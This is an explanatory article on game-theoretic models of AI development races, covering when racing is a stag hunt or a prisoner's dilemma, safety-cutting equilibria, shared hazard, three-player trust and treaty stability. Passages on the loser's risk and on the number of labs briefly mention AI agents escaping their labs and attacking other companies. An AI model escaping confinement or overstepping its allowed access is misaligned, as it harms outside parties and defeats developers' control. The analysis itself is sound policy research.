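Roussel and colleagues concede that conditions for a moratorium currently seem limited, but they believe leaders are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The trend they describe is real, but a government can found a safety institute and still consider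 falling behind the greater danger.

### What would settle the question

Better estimates of *p* would help most. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Typical estimates of extinction risk in those surveys are around 5%, but many respondents see at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 15%, so the surveys don't settle which one it is.

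Both players' estimates also have to be above the threshold. Suppose American leaders put the risk at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%. China would then build regardless of what the United States did. If American leaders knew this, their best reply would be to build as well, even though they thought the risk was high. Xi Jinping has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, but that reveals little about how likely he thinks it is. Safety research that cut the risk from 20% to 5% would make the race much less dangerous, but it would also make an agreement to hold back harder to sustain.

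How leaders rank the outcomes matters as much as the risk. In the LessWrong model, the threshold between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, so even an extreme fear of defeat can't turn the first into the second. But a player who fears defeat more must be more confident that the rival will cooperate before cooperating itself. If A considers losing as bad as a catastrophe, the required confidence at *p* = 20% rises from 44% to 80%. A leader who expects a rival's victory to be tolerable needs less confidence.

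The value of winning may also be larger than a nine-to-one ratio implies. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives almost forever. An aging head of state or chief executive might accept a much higher risk for that than the public would.

Some models build in a preference for winning. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that each country wants to maximize its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, which produces a prisoner's dilemma. That formula leaves out catastrophe, so no level of danger could change the result. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which China and the United States sabotage each other, and finds possible conditions for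 cooperation only after adding the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Similarly, the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in each round, and becomes a dilemma only when the maximum risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

The game also depends on whether the loser's system can cause a catastrophe. In Conitzer's example, building a system adds 1 to the builder's payoff, and each system built lowers both players' payoffs by *r*. If the dangers add up, two systems lower each player's payoff by 2*r*. With *r* = 1/4, both players are better off if both build than if neither does. With *r* = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With *r* = 3/2, building harms even the builder, so each player should hold back whatever the other does. If two systems are no more dangerous than one, this last case becomes the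 stag hunt of the flammable house. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions about danger.

The LessWrong model can also include the chance, *k*, that the loser's system causes a catastrophe even though the winner's is safe. If A builds when its rival builds, A still gains (1 − *p*)*W*, but also adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*k*|*D*|. Holding back is therefore better if *k* is greater than *W*/|*D*|, which is 11% when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. With *p* at 20% and *k* at 12%, holding back is best whatever the other player does, so neither player needs to trust the other.

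Whether *k* could be that high depends on the kind of danger. A superintelligence that gave its owner control of the world could probably stop a second one, so *k* would be close to zero. Dangers from weaker systems are more likely to add up, because each lab whose agents can break out and attack other companies adds another source of attacks. But those harms have so far been small compared with what the labs earn. In Conitzer's game, when dangers add up, a player has no reason to hold back alone until its own system does it more harm than good.

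## How rivalry turns into less safety

In the games described so far, a developer either speeds up or holds back. Real developers can also make small cuts to safety work, such as running one fewer test before a release, and their rivals can respond with small cuts of their own. Models in which each competitor chooses how careful to be help explain why developers are tempted to make these cuts.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

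*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

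A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better when

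*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

For example, suppose the two teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team would get a payoff of 0.3 by accepting defeat but almost 0.4 by overtaking. At a safety level of 0.4, it gets 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to overtake. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster to 20%, and doubling enmity to 1 instead would raise it to 80%.

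The second team never wins in this equilibrium, but the possibility that it could win is enough to make the leader give up more than half of its safety.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. At μ = 1, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is as large as the advantage a team gets from abandoning safety altogether. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

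| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, partly because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

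Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead can't react to a close rival. The race is most dangerous either when teams know only their own capability or when they know everyone's, depending on the enmity between them and how much skill matters.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. As a result, if two teams are exactly level in their model, the leader's safety is zero and disaster is certain. The leading American labs are close together but still spend money on safety, and OpenAI paused twice, so the formula does not literally describe them.

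*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck sometimes lets the weaker one win. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to settle the outcome. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are closely matched and cut safety drastically. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are nearly decisive.

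### Do leaders or laggards cut more corners?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always makes the leader safer when capabilities are public. The laggard's safety doesn't matter, because the laggard never finishes first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result by letting the laggard deploy an inferior system and hope that it works.

In one model, two states gain knowledge of a technology at random times. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would.

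If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance, the laggard waits. Catching up then raises the danger, because both states have something worth deploying. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys a system it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case catching up lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a system it understands better.

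China and the United States could fit the dangerous case, with strong mutual distrust and a follower only months behind. If so, the effect of export controls on safety depends on how well they work. Controls that put China hopelessly far behind might make it stop competing for a decisive advantage, while weaker ones might leave it frustrated but still able to take risks to catch up. We can't determine from the model how large a gap would produce either effect, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity may be a better policy than adjusting the gap.

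They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above 17%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. Research that cut the chance of disaster from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous, because both states would stop waiting and deploy their most powerful version. This is called risk compensation, and people debate whether seat belts have a similar effect. It is less of a worry between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is a clear gain.

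### A shared hazard and a private prize

The loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* focuses on this shared danger among three labs, where a catastrophe at any one destroys the future profits of all three. The labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

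In this model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research into stronger AI. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the lab uses the rest to serve customers. A lab that goes faster reaches each dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge, even though its safety share hasn't fallen.

Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Each lab must decide how much total hazard another month of delay has to remove to be worthwhile. If a common rule slows all the labs together, their ranking stays the same. Their only cost is waiting longer for profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, so they should accept the delay if it removes at least that much hazard.

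A racing lab has two further reasons to hurry. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, which is worth another 2.5% to it. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a lab's speed that falls on its rivals and that it therefore ignores. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Arriving a month earlier gains a lab 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75%, so it will slow down only if the delay removes three times that much hazard, or about 8.3%. This threshold is 33 times the 0.25% that would apply under a common rule.

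Removing each force separately gives the following results:

| | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
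| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

How much of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule is due to the contest, and how much to the hazard externality, depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap, and the hazard externality accounts for the other 9%. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, it accounts for 61% and the contest for 39%. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% and the hazard externality for 35%.

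The order matters so much because the forces multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the influence of every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest. Quoting the 91% alone is therefore misleading. The balance also changes if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it last. Its average falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

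Different policies address the two causes. Making a lab pay for the harm it does to others addresses the hazard externality. In Tan's two-competitor model, liability would stop premature deployment if it reached twice the harm each competitor suffers in a catastrophe. No court could collect that much afterwards, so the threat of liability would have to deter labs beforehand. Sharing the prize addresses the contest. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the value at stake lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

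### How much of this is assumed

Gan assumes the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs, taking all three from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half of their compute for research, and then works out how much a head start must matter to make them do so. By this estimate, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. The model therefore can't be used to predict how fast labs would race, only to estimate how strong the contest must be to explain a given speed and how much slower they would go under a common rule.

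The 69-month figure also assumes, among other things, that compute doubles every six months. By the end of such a slow takeoff, each lab would have almost 3,000 times as much compute as at the start, so even 0.06% of it would exceed the lab's original supply. Labs might not keep buying chips that fast during a slowdown.

The common rule is also best only for the three companies. It leaves out the public, who would lose much more than the labs' profits in a catastrophe but would also wait longer for new medicines if AI is delayed. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe. That seems a more realistic guide to what a government might impose.

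For some inputs, such as a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose the assumed speed. When the same danger falls in fewer months, each month at a dangerous level carries more risk, so labs gain more by hurrying through. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race even harder, at the maximum of 95% of compute.

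The model also fails to fit when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past the assumed speed. Typical estimates in surveys of AI researchers are below that limit, though Gan reasonably replies that the chance should be higher for a full-speed takeoff than for AI in general. Still, someone who thinks the danger is about 5% even at full speed can't use these results to blame the contest.

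### One careful lab, open publication and the Accord

If only one lab limits its research, its rivals slow down a little:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all labs keep the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

So a lab that almost stops its research achieves 27% of what a common rule would. Most of that effect comes from the lab's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%.

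This is better than the replacement objection suggests, because each lab in the model creates its own share of the danger. But if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab earns anyway, slight restraint by one lab makes the others speed up instead. A voluntary promise to follow the common rule wouldn't last either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

Full open publication does much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would bear all the hazard it added. In the model, the labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone ordering them to.

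Gan describes this as an ideal. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing research also brings labs level, which is the worst case in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a team can still win by cutting safety. Gan's result holds only if publication removes every way of getting ahead, including carelessness about safety.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge on controls and audits, and concludes that it will not slow the race, because a lab that signed it gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

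Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even as the labs raised capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The same safety effort under a common rule would bring the chance down to 4.1%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would undo 26–34% of the improvement. This is risk compensation again, but here it reduces the benefit of safety work without eliminating it.

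A fall of 21 percentage points would be a very good result for a one-page pledge. But that estimate depends on audits making labs spend five times as much of their compute on safety, and the Accord doesn't require them to.

### Is it better to have fewer competitors?

In the main version of Gan's model, two racing labs spend 11% of compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, spending rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four or five, spending reaches the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't raise the total hazard at a given speed. If each new lab instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

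*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that fragmentation is dangerous. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, because each firm is trying to outpace more rivals.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to leave them worse off. This resembles Tan's suicide region, but here the number of firms determines whether they reach it. Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate" and hope to win, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work.

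More computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner, but it reduces the risk only when the number of firms is below the same critical number, because firms then spend enough of it on safety. With more firms than that, it increases the risk. Limits on compute could therefore increase the risk in a market with very few labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a careful firm, and expect rivals to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to caution.

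Polborn (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In its model, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player, so all players end up equally restrained, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they can all be. With more players, a slightly stronger system is less likely to change who wins, so players have less reason to take the extra risk.

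The results differ mostly because the models combine dangers differently. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the others raises the danger for everyone by the full amount, however many players there are. In Gan's main version, each new lab makes every other lab's contribution to the danger smaller, and so easier to ignore. Polborn's result also requires a fairly small prize. By the paper's formula, a third player weakens the temptation if the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, but strengthens it if the gain is larger.

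Polborn's assumption fits a single disaster that the most reckless lab would cause for everyone. With separate accidents, such as agents escaping from one lab after another, the risk grows with the number of labs. Accidents of this kind have happened, so having fewer labs looks safer for now. But merging labs would concentrate control over the technology.

### Common ground, and what nobody has measured

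In all of these models, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the competitors know the danger and still choose less safety than they would if they decided jointly. If these models are right, warning executives about catastrophe will not be enough, because the pressure comes from what they gain by being ahead.

Reducing that gain has the widest support of any remedy. Lower enmity never raises the danger in Armstrong's and Stafford's models, and a smaller prize reduces it in Gan's model and usually in Polborn's. There is much less agreement about whether labs should be close together, how many there should be, and whether they should know each other's capabilities.

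None of the models measures how much time a lab saves by being less careful. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, while Gan fixes the safety budget and varies the speed. Rivalry will do less damage than either model implies if most safety work takes little time, but it could do more if proving a system safe takes years. OpenAI's estimate of the computing power that monitoring needs is a rare public figure, but it covers only one precaution and doesn't measure how much danger that precaution removes.

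Nobody has measured enmity either, and it could differ greatly between the race among AI developers and the race between the US and China. Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI signed the same open letter on pacing, so they may not regard each other's safe success as a disaster. American and Chinese leaders have shown fewer signs of such trust.

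## What a third competitor changes

Most of the models of restraint so far have only two players, such as the United States and China in Root's. The real race has three leading American developers and several Chinese followers. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs will never get near the frontier, but one extra competitor is enough to upset strategies that work between two.

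### Trusting two rivals at once

In the two-player model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the payoff is *W* for winning safely, −*W* for losing, and −|*D*| for everyone if there is a catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Adding a third player also requires assuming that everyone who builds is equally likely to finish first.

If player A holds back while anyone else builds, A gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|, as before. If A builds, its payoff depends on how many rivals build too:

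- If neither does, A is sure to finish first and gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|.
- If one does, A is as likely to win as to lose, so the prize cancels out and A gets −*p*|*D*|.
- If both do, A wins one time in three and loses two times in three, so it gets −(1 − *p*)*W*/3 − *p*|*D*|.

A's gain from building rather than holding back is (1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*| if both rivals hold back, (1 − *p*)*W* if one builds, and ⅔(1 − *p*)*W* if both build.

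When A is certain that neither rival will build, A gains by building only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *p*|*D*|, the same condition as with one rival. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt therefore stays at *p* = 10%.

The trust A needs does change. Let *q* be the probability that any one rival holds back, and suppose the rivals decide independently. Both hold back with probability *q*², exactly one builds with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and both build with probability (1 − *q*)². A should hold back when

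*q*²*p*|*D*| ≥ (1 − *p*)*W* [*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) + ⅔(1 − *q*)²]

With *p* = 20% and |*D*| = 9*W*, the left side is 1.8*q*²*W*, and the term in front of the bracket is 0.8*W*. Dividing by 0.8*W* and multiplying out the bracket gives

2.25*q*² ≥ ⅔ + ⅔*q* − ⅓*q*², or 7.75*q*² − 2*q* − 2 ≥ 0

This holds when *q* is at least 65.3%. With one rival, 44.4% was enough. The same steps give the other rows:

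| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Confidence needed in one rival | Confidence needed in each of two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% | 79% |
| 20% | 44% | 65% |
| 30% | 26% | 49% |
| 50% | 11% | 31% |

A needs more confidence in each rival because two separate decisions now have to go the right way, not because it has become more cautious. It still needs about the same assurance that nobody will build. At 65.3% confidence in each rival, the chance that both hold back is 42.7%, slightly below the 44.4% that A required with one rival. A player that is 50% sure of each rival would hold back against either one alone, but it builds when facing both because the chance that neither builds is only 25%. With four rivals, it would have to be about 80% sure of each to hold back.

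These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the rivals decide independently. If one law binds both of them, so that they always make the same choice, A needs only 35% confidence that they will hold back. That is less than it needs with a single rival, because building gains A less when two others also build. One rule that covers two labs is therefore worth much more to a third than a separate promise from each.

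### Punishing one rival without hurting another

A player that can respond to a defection needs less trust at the start. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an AI race that lasts many rounds. In each round, every company chooses whether to develop safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, which costs 1 per round. The companies split a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes the race first also wins a large prize.

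Suppose there are three companies and one is unsafe. Their speeds add up to 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. The unsafe company gets 4 × 1.5/3.5 = 1.71, and each safe company gets 4/3.5 − 1 = 0.14. The other cases work the same way:

| Number of unsafe companies | Each safe company earns | Each unsafe company earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | – |
| One | 0.14 | 1.71 |
| Two | 0 | 1.50 |
| Three | – | 1.33 |

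If only these earnings counted, each round would be a deadlock, because all three companies earn more when all are unsafe than when all are safe. Their reason for restraint is the chance of a disaster that wipes out an unsafe company's earnings.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. One company is always safe and another is always unsafe. The third is a reciprocator, which starts safe and then stays safe only if everyone was safe in the previous round. From the second round on, the possible groups earn the following amounts per round:

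| Group | Always unsafe | Always safe | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is always unsafe | – | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One always unsafe, two always safe | 1.71 | 0.14 | – |
| One of each | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| One always unsafe, two reciprocators | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |
| Two always unsafe, one always safe | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Two always unsafe, one reciprocator | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |

With one defector, one reciprocator and one always-safe company, the defector earns 1.71 in the first round and the other two earn 0.14 each. The reciprocator then retaliates by becoming unsafe too. This reduces the defector's earnings by 0.21 per round, about an eighth, but it still earns more than four times what it would have if everyone had been safe. The always-safe company's earnings fall from 0.14 to zero.

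In a race between two companies, retaliation does no such damage because there is no third company to hurt. The same formula gives a lone defector 2.4 per round, which falls to 2 when its rival retaliates.

Mistakes are also harder to undo among three. If two reciprocators are both safe until one accidentally lapses, they then take turns being unsafe, so each is still safe half the time. With three reciprocators, a lapse by A makes both B and C retaliate in the next round. In the round after that, B and C retaliate against each other, even though A was safe in the previous round, and A retaliates against both of them. All three then stay unsafe permanently.

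A more tolerant reciprocator could overlook one unsafe rival, but then a real defector would keep its 1.71 indefinitely. It would be better to punish only the defector, for example with a fine, the loss of its chip supply or exclusion from shared research. Matching a rival's speed can't single out the defector, because moving faster takes business from everyone.

### When each strategy wins

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 companies that tend to copy strategies that have earned more. Which strategy spreads depends mainly on whether the race is short or long.

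In a short race, the final prize outweighs ordinary earnings. A safe company gets a third of the prize if all three companies are safe and nothing if anyone is unsafe. An unsafe company gets all of it if the other two are safe, half if one other is unsafe, and a third if everyone is. It also finishes 1.5 times as fast. If *r* is the chance that constant unsafe development ends in disaster, safety tends to win out when

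⅓ > (1 − *r*) × 1.5 × (1 + ½ + ⅓)

which means *r* has to be above 88%. With two companies the threshold is 78%, and with five it is 94%. All the companies would be better off being safe once *r* is above 33%, however many there are. So the range in which they race against their own joint interest grows from 33–78% with two companies to 33–88% with three and 33–94% with five. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe company, which then wins.

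In a short race, even one between only two companies, reciprocators do no better than companies that always play safe. A defector gets half a step ahead in the first round, keeps that lead when the reciprocator speeds up to match its pace, and takes the prize. A third company makes matters worse.

In a long race, ordinary earnings matter more than the prize, so retaliation has time to hurt. In the main version of the model, a disaster affects only the company responsible, and the formulas spare a reciprocator that has turned unsafe in retaliation, which flatters it. In another version, a disaster wipes out everyone's earnings, which suits AI better. If nobody detects unsafe work in time to penalize it, the formulas for this version imply that each strategy can displace constant unsafe development above these levels of risk:

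| | Two companies | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Short race, always safe or reciprocator | 78% | 88% |
| Long race, reciprocator | 50% | 75% |
| Long race, always safe | 74% | 92% |

The reciprocator's thresholds in the long race, 50% and 75%, are also the points above which the companies earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe. Restraint is less attractive to three companies because they split the same market three ways while each still pays the full cost of safety. So retaliation still works in a long race with a third company if the others are all reciprocators. It can fail in mixed groups, like the one in which the faithful company lost everything.

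These percentages are all very high because a company in this model loses only what it has earned if there is a disaster. In the LessWrong model, a catastrophe can be nine times as bad as winning is good. We therefore can't use the thresholds to judge how dangerous AI must be before developers hold back. The direction of the change is more useful, and it is the same in every row.

People disagree about whether the AI race is short or long. It is short if superintelligence is a few years away and gives its owner a decisive advantage, and long if countries gain mostly by spreading AI through their economies. A reciprocator has a much better chance in a long race.

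### Letting the other two fight

A third player can also wait while its rivals weaken each other. The standard illustration is a three-person duel, or truel. Each turn, a randomly chosen player shoots, and the last survivor wins. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* (Amengual and Toral) gives an example in which player A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50%. Each player does best by aiming at the stronger of its two opponents, so A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A.

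Nobody aims at C. Since everyone is equally likely to shoot next, the chance that B is the first to go is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 43.5%, and the chance that A goes first is 56.5%. C then faces the survivor in a duel, in which each player's chance of winning is proportional to its hit rate. C beats A 33.3% of the time and B 38.5% of the time. The overall chances of surviving are:

- A: 43.5% × 66.7% = 29.0%
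- B: 56.5% × 61.5% = 34.8%
- C: 43.5% × 33.3% + 56.5% × 38.5% = 36.2%

The worst shot, C, is the most likely to survive, and the best shot, A, is the least likely. If all three had chosen their targets at random, A would have survived 43.5% of the time and C only 21.7%.

Sometimes C should even miss on purpose. Suppose the players shoot in the fixed order C, B, A. If C fires into the air, B shoots at A and hits 80% of the time. If B hits, C shoots first in a duel with B and wins 55.6% of the time. If B misses, A eliminates B, and C has one shot at A. C's chance of surviving is 0.8 × 55.6% + 0.2 × 50%, or 54%. If C aims at A instead, the chance falls to 33%, because a hit would leave C facing B, who would shoot first.

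But weakness is an advantage only when the players are fairly close in skill. If the hit rates are 100%, 50% and 20%, the same calculation for the random order gives A a 49% chance, B 29% and C 22%. Amengual and Toral find that, over all possible hit rates in the random-order game, the strongest player is the favorite more often than either of the others. In a league where everyone plays everyone, the best shooters win most often. The two stronger players may also be able to hold their fire until the weakest has to shoot.

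A more basic limit of the comparison with AI is that a truelist who waits shoots just as well later, whereas a developer that waits falls behind. And if the winner of the first fight gains a decisive advantage, the third party gets no chance to win a second duel. The truel fits hostile acts such as sabotage and sanctions better than research. American export controls, for instance, target the strongest foreign rival, so a middle power with a modest AI industry may attract little attention while the United States and China obstruct each other.

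### Why small treaties hold more easily

Two of the three players could instead form an alliance. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) studies how large a group of countries can sustain an agreement without outside enforcement. In one example, each country that cooperates gives up 4 units of payoff and adds 3 to every country's payoff, including its own.

With two countries, each gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 when both cooperate. If one leaves, the other would get −1 by continuing alone, so it stops too, and both get nothing. A country that leaves therefore loses 2, so the agreement holds.

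With three countries, each gets 5 when all cooperate. If one leaves, it gets 6. The other two get 2 each if they keep cooperating and nothing if they stop, so they continue. Each country wants to be the one that leaves, because it knows the other two won't punish it by stopping.

A similar problem weakens the punishment for a brief breach. Suppose a country that cheats once must make amends by cooperating for one round while the others do not. Each punisher gets 3 in that round. In a two-country agreement, the punisher would have got only 2 by resuming cooperation at once, so it prefers to punish. In a three-country agreement, each punisher would have got 5 if they had all resumed cooperation, so they would rather forgive, and the cheater can foresee this.

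The limit on numbers depends on the payoffs. By Barrett's formula, full cooperation among *N* countries can hold only if

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is what each cooperating country adds to the payoff of those that don't cooperate, and *d* is what it adds to the payoff of those that do. In the example, the limit is 7/3, so two countries can cooperate fully but three can't. Under the formula, very large agreements are possible only where they achieve little. If each country's cooperation adds only 1 to everyone's payoff and costs 149, as many as 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each then gains only 1 in total.

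Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) had already reached a similar conclusion about resources that many countries share. Treaties with few members have a better record. *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success, but adds that cooperation is not guaranteed even in a small group.

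The formula may not hold generally. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus about small coalitions rests on particular worked examples. Barrett also assumes that countries are identical and that outsiders enjoy every benefit of the treaty. An AI agreement could change the second assumption by denying outsiders chips, cloud computing or customers. Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade restrictions between members and non-members in this way.

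### Two American developers and China

In the three-player payoff model, with China treated as a single player, a binding pact to hold back lets OpenAI and Anthropic be sure of each other. At *p* = 20%, each lab then needs 44% confidence that China will hold back, instead of 65% confidence in both rivals. If the labs have only 40% confidence in China, each would rather build, even with the pact.

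The pact may also reassure China. If Chinese leaders can see that it is firm and believe the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, their best reply is to hold back as well. But the pact does not bind China, and if its leaders put the risk at 5%, they will build. China then expects to gain 0.5*W*, and each American lab expects to lose 1.4*W*.

An agreement between any other pair would have the same gap. One between China and a single American lab would be politically almost impossible, and it would not bind the other lab. A treaty between the two governments would cover both labs only if Washington could make them comply. This is a strong argument for passing a domestic law before or alongside a treaty, because a law that binds both labs would reduce the number of players from three to two. The law would have to cover Google as well, and Beijing would have to bind its own dozen or so developers.

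How China would respond to a pact also depends on what the two American labs would do if China refused to join. In Barrett's example, the outsider can free-ride because the other two still gain by cooperating without it. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the two labs gain nothing by holding back while China builds. They would start building again, so China couldn't refuse and expect them to keep holding back. If every lab's system is dangerous, restraint by two is worth something even without China. That makes the pact more useful but the labs' threat to abandon it less believable, a tension that supporters of partial agreements rarely acknowledge.

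Private deals are easier when there are few leading labs, because each lab can readily identify possible partners and notice violations. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes bilateral agreements in which labs share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and check each other's compliance without an outside referee. But each deal must be negotiated and checked separately, and the number of possible pairs rises from three among three labs to ten among five.

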